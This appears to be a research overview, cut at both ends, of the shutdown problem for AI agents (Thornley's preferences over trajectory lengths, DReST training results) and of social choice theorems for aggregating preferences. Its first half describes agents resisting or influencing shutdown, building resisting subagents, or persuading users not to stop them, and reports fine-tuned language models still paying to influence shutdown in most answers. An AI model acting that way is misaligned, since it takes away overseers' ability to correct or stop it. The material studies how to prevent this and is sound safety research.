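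The main condition is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their chances. For example, if a wheel decides the flavour of a free ice cream, a customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay the server a dollar to bias the spin. Thornley derives a principle he calls Neutrality from POST, this condition and three others that he expects competent agents to meet. Suppose lotteries X and Y have the same possible run lengths. If X is at least as good as Y at every length, and better at one or more, a neutral agent reliably chooses X, even if Y makes a long run much more likely.

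| Option | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

In Thornley's example, resisting shutdown makes it less likely but leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip whether or not it is shut down. An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each outcome. It allows shutdown because that gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 if it is shut down, and 3 rather than 2 if it isn't.

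Neutrality does not determine which option an agent should choose when one is better if the agent runs briefly and the other is better if it runs longer. For example, an agent that manages its user's money might have to choose between earning $1 now and earning $3 at the next step if it is still running. An agent that could not make such choices would be useless for anything that requires investment. Thornley therefore adds conditions that yield a stronger principle, Neutrality+.

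He first assumes that the agent satisfies all four standard axioms among lotteries whose runs all have the same length, so that it has a utility function for each length. The designers then have to decide how these scales compare. To make a dollar count equally in short and long runs, they train the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. Each gives an even chance of a short or a long run, but one pays $1 only if the run is short and the other only if it is long. Random choice between the two could also reflect a gap in the agent's preferences, so the designers use the small-improvement test as a training target and train the agent to reliably choose whichever lottery they have slightly improved.

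It is easiest to see how the conditions combine when short and long runs are equally likely. Investing yields $0 in a short run and $3 in a long one. Because a dollar counts equally in both, the agent is indifferent between investing and an imaginary option that yields $1 in a short run and $2 in a long one. By Neutrality, it prefers the imaginary option to taking the money now, which yields $1 in either case. By transitivity, it prefers to invest. Thornley uses a weakened form of independence to extend the result to other odds and any finite number of lengths. Writing X₁ for what X yields at the first length, X₂ for the second, and so on, the agent reliably chooses X over Y whenever:

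u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + …

The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in this sum, so it is not an expected utility. The agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing she does can change her chance of dying at each moment. Ignoring the probabilities can lead the agent to choose badly. Suppose it can take $5 now that it must give back if it is still running at the next step, or wait and earn $4 then. With equal scales the sums are 5 and 4, so it takes the $5, even if the chance that the run ends early is one in a thousand. Designers can give short runs a smaller scale, but only in training, before anyone knows the odds the agent will face.

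Neutrality+ also ranks every pair of lotteries with the same finite set of possible lengths, apart from ties. According to Thornley, those are the only choices that arise after training, and he accepts that his agents' preferences will then be complete. The agents lack preferences between definite lengths, and training uses that lack to produce an agent that ignores how likely each length is.

Whether such an agent allows shutdown depends on whether resisting would leave it with fewer resources for making paperclips. Thornley thinks it nearly always would, since resistance takes time, energy or computing power. He discusses two kinds of exception. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch because that is the best site, and having several switches helps in that case. An agent might also take its own survival as evidence of its power. If it expects to make ten paperclips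 after resisting and surviving, the sums are 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown, so under Neutrality+ it resists. Thornley answers that surviving after very little effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his numbers, that attempt raises its chance of a long run from 10% to 10.01%. This is reassuring only if the agent reasons about evidence as he expects.

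An agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley points out that exact copies would inherit its neutrality. To build capable agents without that neutrality, the agent would have to train them, and it would face the same difficulties that human developers face in giving a system the right goals.

### Training a gap

POST requires an agent to choose randomly between trajectory lengths, but ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, tends to produce an agent that always picks the action with the highest reward. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward function that favours variety, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

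The agent goes through the same environment many times without being able to tell one run from another. In each run it earns a preliminary reward, c/m, where c is the value it collected and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trainer then multiplies this by a factor that depends on earlier runs:

reward = λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, N is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is how many lengths are available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The term (i−1)/k is how many times each length would have come up if the agent had chosen every length equally often. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has had seven short runs and three long ones. On the eleventh run, the factor is 0.9² = 0.81 for another short run and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a long one.

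An agent that could count its runs would alternate between the lengths instead of choosing at random. This agent can't count them, so it has to use the same probabilities every time. Over two runs with full preliminary rewards, an agent that always chooses the same length earns 1 + 0.9^0.5 ≈ 1.949. An agent that tosses a coin earns about 2.001 on average, because half the time its second run has a different length and earns 0.9^−0.5 ≈ 1.054. The paper proves that, with more than one run in a series, every policy that maximises this reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

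Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more, and the coins are worth 1, 2 and 3. They gave each agent 131,072 runs, in series of 64. Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time and collect the coin worth 3. Agents with the DReST reward pressed it about half the time, then collected the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they hadn't. They needed few extra runs to learn this. But these agents learned a separate table of actions for each grid, so the experiment couldn't show whether the gap would carry over to a new situation.

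A follow-up, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, addresses that question. It measures randomness by entropy. With two lengths to choose from, entropy is 0 if the agent always picks the same one, 0.72 for an 80–20 split and 1 for an even split. Neural-network agents on unfamiliar grids scored 0.75 and 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm, against 0 for agents with an ordinary reward. The more random agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, 74% against 67% and 64% for the ordinary-reward agents. The authors had not expected this, and suspect that random choice keeps the agents from memorising the training grids.

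They also fine-tuned four language models on 2,048 prompts. In one prompt, the model must analyse a dataset for an economist. It can shut down after 50,000 steps with an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with one that scores 9 or 7. Training rewards it for dividing its answers between the 5 and the 9. The trained models also did this on new kinds of task, and on average they earned at least 99% of the highest score available for the number of steps they chose.

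A harder test was whether the models would then give up points to influence when they shut down, which the training prompts had not covered. In one example, a brief will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, with a 35% chance of late shutdown. The model can write a script that raises this chance to 75% but lowers both scores by 2. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises expected score writes it, while a neutral model does not. In a second version of the test, the expected gain was smaller.

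| Model | Entropy of chosen length, ordinary reward → DReST | Pays to influence shutdown | Pays when the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

DReST training moved every model in the direction Thornley's theory predicts. General noisiness doesn't explain all of the change, because noise would push the rates towards 50%, and Qwen's fell below that when the gain was small. The models also continued to influence shutdown at least 92% of the time when doing so improved their work.

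But Neutrality predicts a rate of zero, and on the main test all four models still paid in about two thirds of their answers or more. Too little randomness probably isn't the whole reason. With only eight answers to each prompt, a model that chose between the options with equal probability would score about 0.90 on the entropy measure. gpt-oss-20b scored 0.88 and still paid 75% of the time. Either these models don't meet the further conditions that Thornley expects of competent agents, or their lack of preference didn't carry over to a new kind of question. The models were also only stating what they would do, and their answers had no consequences.

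In October 2026 the researchers reported that some of their earlier language-model results were partly due to the order of the options. They reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering. In the new results, most of the randomness remains when the order stays the same.

### Whether a gap costs the agent anything

Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B. For a POST-agent, A+ and A might be short runs with five and four paperclips, and B might be a long run. The agent starts with A+, and a trader offers to swap A+ for B, then B for A. The agent has no preference against either swap. If it accepts each with probability 1/2, it ends up with A a quarter of the time, although it could have kept A+.

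The agent's preferences allow this loss but don't force it. Thornley's rule prevents it by forbidding the agent to take an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, the agent refuses to trade B for A. It doesn't regard B as worse than A+, so it has lost nothing by its own standards.

Sami Petersen turned this rule into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen assumes Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than transitivity and named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if, whenever X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, the agent does not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. The agent with A+, A and B satisfies this condition, but the coffee drinker does not. Preferences meet it exactly when filling all their gaps could produce a complete and transitive ranking. Nobody has to fill the gaps, so a designer can require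 Suzumura consistency and still leave completeness out.

Petersen's choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences, then discards any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. At the start, the agent has A+ and can plan to end with A+, B or A. It rejects A because A+ is better. If it swaps A+ for B, keeping B and taking A both look acceptable when it compares only those two, but it discards A because A was worse than A+ earlier.

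Petersen proves that a Suzumura-consistent agent that follows this rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another available plan. If the agent picks its favourite plan afresh at each step, the proof must assume, under uncertainty, that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This assumption is unnecessary if the agent reasons backwards from the end of the decision problem. A simpler rule that ignores earlier comparisons does not guarantee this result even when the agent reasons backwards, so the result depends on the agent remembering what it could have had.

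That memory raises a concern that Petersen calls trammelling. After turning down a short run with five paperclips, the agent refuses a short run with four and sticks with the long run. In that choice, it behaves as if it preferred long runs to short ones, which is what POST should prevent. After many choices, an agent might behave like this all the time.

Petersen argues that an agent that knows what choices lie ahead does not really acquire new preferences. He compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water and sets off towards one at random. Once it is walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. The argument doesn't work when the agent meets choices it had never considered. For cases without chance events, Petersen proves that no completion occurs if the available options stay the same, and that if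 new ones appear, the number of mutually unranked options limits how much completion occurs. Some sets of options remain unranked however many choices the agent makes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that these will include the options that matter for shutdown.

### Whether the agent would fill the gap itself

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent would gain by completing its preferences even if it can already avoid exploitation. Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences as harmless, using the example of someone who will not swap anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. He changed his mind because such a person may be missing out on improvements.

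In their example, an agent with incomplete preferences is a committee whose members each have a veto. John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to replace it. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. Both like sausage most and cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of those two. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though going through anchovy would get them to pepperoni, which both prefer.

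They can solve this with a contract. John gives up his veto over switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his over switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If one kind of offer is much more common than the other, John or David may lose from the deal, so they let chance decide whether each veto is waived. They set the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. Suppose they would otherwise get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. A contract that moves 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni changes this to 20%, 30% and 50%, which both prefer.

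Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third. The small-improvement test detects this same pattern, so every POST-agent has it. They conclude that such preferences are unstable because the agent has an incentive to rewrite or bind itself until its preferences are complete. They don't claim a fully rigorous proof, and they leave open whether someone could get around the argument to use incomplete preferences for safety.

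Petersen denies that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. His agent chooses between whole plans, so if a plan through anchovy is better than one that stays with mushroom, the agent already has a reason not to stay and needs no contract. John and David need one because they look ahead when they sign it but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency. They reply that it is realistic if a designer or a training process shapes the preferences of an agent that then acts shortsightedly. They also suggest replacing the value of each pizza with the value of what it might later be traded for, but they don't work out the details.

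Thornley's reply is similar. An agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it, so they don't force it to complete its preferences. His derivation of Neutrality+ suggests a further answer. A contract can only improve things if there is a third option that the agent ranks against neither of two others. If the agent already ranks all the lotteries it meets after training, they include no such option. This answer depends on the derivation being sound, and the tested language models were far from satisfying Neutrality.

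Suppose mushroom stands for a worse short run, pepperoni for a better short run, and anchovy for a long one. Then even the contract that Wentworth and Lorell describe replaces worse short runs with better ones and leaves the frequency of long runs unchanged. But the agent now prefers a long run to a poor short one. It will carry that preference into later choices that the contract did not cover, which is dangerous because it may give up something else it values to avoid shutdown.

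AI Impacts (2021), a research project, lists four conditions under which an incentive to become coherent would lead an entity to change without outside help. The entity must be able to detect its incoherence. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for it to prioritize the problem. It must treat the loss as a reason to change, though it could instead conclude that losing the money is acceptable because each trade was acceptable. It must also be able to change its own preferences.

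A capable agent could probably detect a gap in its preferences by noticing that it chooses at random. The gap may carry little risk of loss if the agent remembers what it has turned down and few people are trying to exploit it. Its ability to alter its own preferences depends partly on its developers. An agent that can't change its own parameters could still do so indirectly if it helps to train the next version. The developers could also fill the gap, for example by retraining an agent whose random choices annoy customers.

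If an agent does become more coherent, AI Impacts expects it to resemble its earlier self. Suppose it neither reliably accepts nor reliably refuses a red ball in exchange for any number of blue balls between ten and fifteen. It is more likely to settle on an exchange rate of twelve than to develop a strange new desire. For POST, settling on a rate would mean adopting one between paperclips and longer life, which the designers left out on purpose. AI Impacts finds some pressure in this direction but says that it may often be too weak to matter. No system in the DReST experiments had the chance to change its own preferences, so the evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

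### Dropping continuity as well

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for dropping two axioms, for different reasons. Their case for dropping completeness concerns the preferences a system attributes to people. Developers commonly ask human raters which of two answers is better without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. A rater who has to choose anyway may choose differently next time. The system then treats her inconsistency as error, which weakens its reason to defer to her. If its model of her preferences allows for incomparable answers, the system can attribute the inconsistency to that instead.

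Benavoli and colleagues argue against continuity using the example of a robot that can be told to shut down. Suppose the robot's utility is the sum of a score for its task and a score for following shutdown instructions. If disobeying loses 1,000 points but adds 2,000 points to the task score, the robot will disobey. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that obeying has to be worth infinitely more than the task. They therefore use a lexicographic ranking, which compares options first on obedience and considers the task only to break ties.

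Such a ranking can be complete and transitive and still violate continuity. Let X be obeying with a task score of 10, Y obeying with a score of 0, and Z disobeying with a score of a million. The robot prefers X to Y and Y to Z. It ranks any gamble between X and Z below Y if there is any chance of Z, because Z involves disobeying. So no gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y, and no real-valued utility function fits. Mathematicians call such values non-Archimedean, because no number of small gains adds up to the large one.

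Lexicographic priority works well when the robot knows which actions count as disobedience. Under uncertainty, nearly every action carries some tiny chance that the robot will fail to carry out an instruction, and these chances will rarely be exactly equal. The robot would then give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance by one in a billion, so its task would hardly ever affect what it chose to do. Designers can avoid this by treating small enough differences as ties, but they then have to choose a threshold, and a series of differences that each fall below it can add up to a large one. Benavoli and colleagues also admit that it would be hard for a system to learn preferences that depend on the instruction from examples of human choices.

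The ranking also has to cover what the robot does before it gets an instruction. A robot that would obey scores the same on obedience whether or not its user tells it to stop. The task then breaks the tie, and it usually goes better if she doesn't, so the robot has a reason to talk her out of it unless the first level forbids that too. If Thornley is right, a POST-agent would not give up anything to dissuade her.

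In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether designers need to drop either axiom. He points to another assumption in Thornley's 2024 theorem, that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the off switch. A dog that would rather eat something nasty may still drop it when its owner asks, and an agent might likewise prefer to keep working but prefer to stop if told to. Such an agent could have a complete ranking and still leave the switch alone. Thornley would reply that training would then have to instil an aversion to resisting, which is the complicated lesson POST was supposed to make unnecessary.

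Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem, among which he counts Thornley's, impose a high safety tax, meaning a loss of performance. He leaves open whether the added safety justifies the loss. The DReST experiments found almost no loss, but they measured how well the agent performed given the run length it chose. An agent can score perfectly on that measure while choosing a short run half the time, even when a long run would achieve twice as much and its user may have preferred it.

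## What the requirements imply when preferences are combined

An AI system that serves many people has to act on some combination of their preferences. Designers can require the combination to be coherent, as they can with a single agent's preferences, but coherent individual preferences don't guarantee a coherent combination.

### Majority cycles

Suppose three raters rank three possible replies to a medical question.

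| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Direct answer | Answer with warnings | Referral to a doctor |
| Ben | Answer with warnings | Referral to a doctor | Direct answer |
| Caro | Referral to a doctor | Direct answer | Answer with warnings |

Each ranking is complete and transitive. Ana and Caro prefer the direct answer to the answer with warnings, and Ana and Ben prefer the answer with warnings to the referral. But Ben and Caro prefer the referral to the direct answer, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. A system that always switched to a reply the majority preferred would never stop switching, like the coffee drinker who pays to swap cups. If all 216 combinations of the three raters' six possible strict rankings are equally likely, a cycle occurs in 12 of them, or about 6%.

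An aggregation rule turns several people's rankings into one collective ranking. In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi (2016) call a rule collectively rational for a property if the collective ranking has that property whenever every individual ranking does. With an odd number of voters, majority voting is collectively rational for completeness, because one side always wins, but not for transitivity.

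### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no other rule avoids the problem without giving up something else. His theorem applies to three or more options and a finite number of voters, and it uses four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any complete and transitive rankings that people might have.
- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
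- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
- Collective rationality: the collective ranking is complete and transitive.

The only rules that satisfy all four are dictatorships, in which the group always shares one particular person's strict preferences, whatever everyone else wants.

Collective rationality is the only coherence requirement among the four conditions. Unanimity and independence concern how the collective ranking relates to the individual rankings. Majority voting satisfies every condition except collective rationality.

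The Borda count satisfies collective rationality but violates independence. With three options, it gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three raters rank x first, y second and z third, and two rank y first, z second and x third. Then y wins with 7 points to 6 for x. If the last two raters move z to the bottom, x gets 8 points and y still has 7. The group now prefers x to y, although nobody has changed their mind about those two options.

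Endriss and Grandi's proof of Arrow's theorem shows what each half of collective rationality contributes. If all rankings are strict and independence holds, the group's ranking of x and y depends only on which people prefer x. A set of people wins for x over y if the group ranks x above y when exactly those people do. Transitivity and unanimity together imply that a set that wins for one pair of options wins for every pair.

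Transitivity also implies that the overlap of two winning sets is also a winning set. Suppose the people in one winning set rank x above y, those in another rank y above z, and only those in both sets rank x above z. The group ranks x above y and y above z, so it must rank x above z, even though only the people in the overlap do.

Completeness implies that if people disagree about a pair of options, one side wins. Any winning set of two or more people can be split into two parts, and either the first part wins or everyone outside it does. If everyone outside it wins, so does their overlap with the original set, which is the second part. So one of the two parts always wins. Repeatedly splitting the winning part eventually leaves a single person, who is the dictator.

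### Weaker requirements on the collective ranking

Designers who don't want a dictator can require less coherence from the group, for example by requiring transitivity for strict preference but not for indifference. In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if collective rankings are complete and meet this weaker requirement, and Arrow's other conditions still hold, the rule must be an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, the group always adopts the unanimous strict preferences of a certain set of people, and each member of that set has a veto. If a member strictly prefers x to y, the group never strictly prefers y to x.

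An oligarchy can include everyone. If all the individual rankings are strict, such a group prefers one option to another only when everyone does, and treats every disagreement as a tie. This is fair, but it settles few choices. As a group, Ana, Ben and Caro would be indifferent between all three replies.

The weakest of these requirements excludes only cycles of strict preference, which is still enough for choosing from a finite menu. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that even then somebody must have a veto, provided that the rule also treats all options alike, extra support for an option never counts against it, and there are at least as many options as voters.

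The proof extends the example of the three raters. If nobody has a veto, the group prefers x to y whenever all but one of its members do. Suppose there are as many options as people, arranged in a circle, and each person ranks them in order around the circle, starting one place further round than the previous person. For each option, all but one person prefers it to the next, so the group does too, and its preferences form a cycle.

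| Coherence requirement on the group | Result | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive | A dictator | None |
| Complete, with transitive strict preferences | An oligarchy | None |
| No cycles of strict preference | At least one voter with a veto | Options treated alike, support never hurts, at least as many options as voters |

All three results assume unrestricted domain, unanimity, independence, at least three options and a finite number of voters.

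A group with few options and many voters can avoid both cycles and vetoes by requiring a large majority. Suppose there are m options, and the group prefers x to y only if more than (m − 1)/m of the voters do. Each step of a cycle would have fewer than 1/m of the voters against it, and a cycle has at most m steps, so at least one voter would agree with every step. That is impossible if no voter has cyclic preferences. A group of 100 people needs 67 votes when there are three options and 91 when there are ten. With 100 options it needs all 100 votes, so everyone has a veto. This approach is of little use for a language model, which can produce a practically unlimited number of replies.

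Endriss and Grandi generalise Arrow's theorem by treating preferences as a graph, with an edge from x to y if x is at least as good as y. They consider rules that decide each edge separately, include every edge that everyone includes, and exclude every edge that nobody includes. Three features of the coherence requirement limit which of these rules can satisfy it. A requirement is implicative if including some edges can force the inclusion of another, as with transitivity. It is disjunctive if it can force the inclusion of at least one of two edges, as with completeness. It is contagious if, throughout the graph, including one edge can force the inclusion of a neighbouring edge, as with transitivity again. If the requirement is both implicative and contagious, only oligarchies satisfy it. If it is disjunctive as well, only dictatorships do.

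Deciding each edge separately is a stricter condition than Arrow's independence when people can be indifferent, because "x is at least as good as y" and "y is at least as good as x" become separate questions. In return, the theorems apply beyond voting. For example, if people sort documents into groups of similar ones, "belongs with" should be transitive, so any rule of this kind that combines their groupings is an oligarchy.

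Requiring transitivity but not completeness also leaves only oligarchies. This result differs from Gibbard's theorem because individual preferences may be incomplete too. Thornley drops completeness for a single agent. A designer who does the same for a group can replace the dictator with an oligarchy, whose members each have a veto, as John and David did on the pizza committee.

### Harsanyi's theorem

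Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. Preferences between lotteries partly show this through the risks a person would take to get one outcome instead of another. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi applied the expected-utility axioms to both individuals and the group.

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the utility functions of n people whose preferences between lotteries satisfy the four standard axioms. Suppose the group's preferences satisfy them too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Harsanyi's theorem states that there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant k such that the group's utility for every outcome o is:

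W(o) = w₁u₁(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o) + k.

A strong Pareto condition makes it possible to choose weights that are all positive. Under this condition, the group strictly prefers X to Y whenever everyone finds X at least as good and somebody strictly prefers it.

Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, so later authors supplied their own. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives a version that starts from a table of utilities.

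| Outcome | First person's utility | Second person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 |

A coin toss between a and b gives each person an expected utility of 1/2, and so does a coin toss between c and d. Both people are indifferent between the two tosses, so the group must be too. Since the group also maximises expected utility, W(a) + W(b) = W(c) + W(d). Setting W(c) to 0 gives W(d) = W(a) + W(b), so the group's utility for d is the sum of the weights, W(a) and W(b), that it assigns to each person's benefit separately.

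The same reasoning works in general. If each person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, the group is indifferent between them, so the group's expected utility can depend only on the individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages the individual and group expected utilities in the same proportions, so the relationship is linear.

The theorem assumes that the group's preferences satisfy independence, which not everyone accepts. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that fairness can give a group a reason to violate it. Suppose a hospital has one dose of medicine and two patients with equal claims to it. If the hospital is indifferent about which patient gets the dose, independence implies that it must also be indifferent between giving the dose to the first patient and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients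 a chance.

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying someone's utility function by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody fixes a scale for each person's utility. The theorem applies to only one set of individual preferences at a time, so the weights could be different if anyone's preferences changed. Arrow's independence condition restricts how the group's preferences respond to such changes, which is why the two theorems are consistent.

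Suppose that whenever two separate groups both prefer x to y, the combined group does too, and strictly so if either group's preference is strict. Given this condition, some agreement between people, and enough variety in their preferences, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) prove in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* that each person has the same relative weight in every group. The result doesn't determine how large anyone's weight should be.

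### Using context to set the weights

Peitler and Schlag try to determine the weights with further conditions. They require the group to satisfy the expected-utility axioms and the strong Pareto condition, and to treat people alike. They then add two conditions they find in Arrow's work. Under independence, the group's ranking of the available options can't depend on what people think of unavailable ones. Under menu independence, removing an option doesn't change how the group ranks the rest. They show that no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions.

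Their solution is to weaken either independence or menu independence so that it covers only comparable options. An option is comparable if each person considers it exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining options. Removing such an option doesn't change the range between anyone's best and worst outcomes. If there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, each solution leaves exactly one rule:

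- Menu-contingent utilitarianism, which weakens menu independence, gives each person's worst available option a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1, then adds up the utilities.
- Setting-contingent utilitarianism, which weakens independence, does the same but takes the best and worst from everything that is possible in the setting, including options that are currently unavailable.

Peitler and Schlag motivate their approach with an example from David Pearce. Four kindergarten children each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y. A fifth child is ill, and she dies under x but recovers under y. If the group considers only which option each child prefers, x wins by four to one.

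If x and y are the only available options, menu-contingent utilitarianism gives x a score of 4 and y a score of 1, because losing one toy takes each of the first four children from the top of their scale to the bottom. The rule therefore chooses x, and the fifth child dies. Setting-contingent utilitarianism also considers possibilities in which one of the other children dies. Compared with death, losing a toy barely lowers a child's score, so y scores nearly 5 while x still scores 4, and the rule chooses y. But if no one thinks to include those possibilities and the setting contains only x and y, it chooses x again.

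Menu-contingent utilitarianism also makes the group incoherent across menus. If the deaths of the other children are added as options, the group switches from x to y, just as the diner switched from chicken to fish when steak was available. The group's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms within each menu, but whoever sets the menu can influence the result by adding an option that nobody would choose.

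### When people's beliefs differ

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. In Savage's theory, each person has her own probabilities, so the group needs a single probability assignment as well as a single utility function.

Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Ann cares only about getting tea and Bob only about getting coffee. Each gets a utility of 1 from their own drink and 0 from the other's, and the group gives them equal weight. By Harsanyi's reasoning, the group should rank plans by the sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. Planning to serve tea if it rains adds 0.8 to the total, and planning to serve coffee adds 0.2. For dry weather, tea adds 0.2 and coffee adds 0.8.

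The group therefore wants tea when it rains and coffee when it is dry, although neither Ann's nor Bob's tastes depend on the weather. An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms has one utility function for all states, so the group violates the axioms. This does not happen if Ann and Bob have the same probabilities or the same utilities, or if one of them has no weight.

Philippe Mongin proved general versions of this result in the 1990s. If people's probabilities and utilities are different enough, no group can satisfy both Savage's axioms and the Pareto condition unless it adopts one person's preferences. The strong Pareto condition rules out even that, because the group would ignore everyone else when that person was indifferent. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had shown in 1979 that combining probabilities and utilities in separate steps doesn't avoid the problem. If such a procedure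 keeps any probabilities that everyone shares and always respects unanimous preferences, one person must supply the probabilities.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) question whether a group should always respect unanimity. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel because each expects to win. Suppose each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and calling off the duel at 0. If each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, each expects 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−5) = 0.4 from fighting. But they can't both be right about their chances. Their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so a group that weights them equally would call off the duel whatever probabilities it used.

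Both men prefer to fight, but for contradictory reasons, so their agreement is weak evidence that fighting is good for them. Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto condition only to choices that depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. With this restriction, the group can satisfy Savage's axioms by using one linear combination of its members' utilities and another of their probabilities, possibly with different weights. Peitler and Schlag note that other authors have weakened the rationality axioms for the group instead.

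### Linked judgements

Majorities can also contradict one another about matters of fact. Suppose a company's policy requires its AI system to refuse a request if and only if the request is dangerous and the answer would add to what is publicly available. Suppose also that three reviewers all apply the policy correctly.

| Reviewer | Is the request dangerous? | Would the answer add anything? | Should the system refuse? |
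|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Caro | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons for refusing, but a majority also rejects refusal, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting to any rule that accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, treats all people alike, and decides every proposition by the same criterion. For propositions linked in this way, any such rule will sometimes produce collective judgements that are incomplete or inconsistent.

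The dilemma has the same structure as the majority cycle. Under transitivity, a group that accepts that x is better than y and y is better than z must accept that x is better than z. In the dilemma, a group that accepts both reasons must accept refusal. In each case, different majorities support the two premises, but only a minority supports both.

The company can restore consistency by voting only on the two reasons and deriving the conclusion, in which case the system refuses, or by voting only on the conclusion, in which case it answers. Averaging the reviewers' probabilities also avoids the contradiction. If the reviewers are certain of their judgements, the averages are 2/3 for danger, 2/3 for adding something and 1/3 for both, which are coherent probabilities. But the system still has to refuse or answer, so the company must decide how high the probability has to be for a refusal.

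### Reward models trained on many people's comparisons

Developers of language models often combine preferences by training a reward model. People compare pairs of replies, the reward model learns to score replies in a way that predicts people's choices, and the developers train the language model to produce replies with high scores. Since the scores are numbers, they give a complete and transitive ranking. Using them therefore makes collective rationality a fixed requirement, and Arrow's theorem implies that the method must violate at least one of the other conditions.

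Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the probability that someone prefers reply x to reply y equal to 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))), where r is the score the model gives a reply. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that these scores rank replies exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count does, if the model can give every reply any score and the developers know how people compare every pair.

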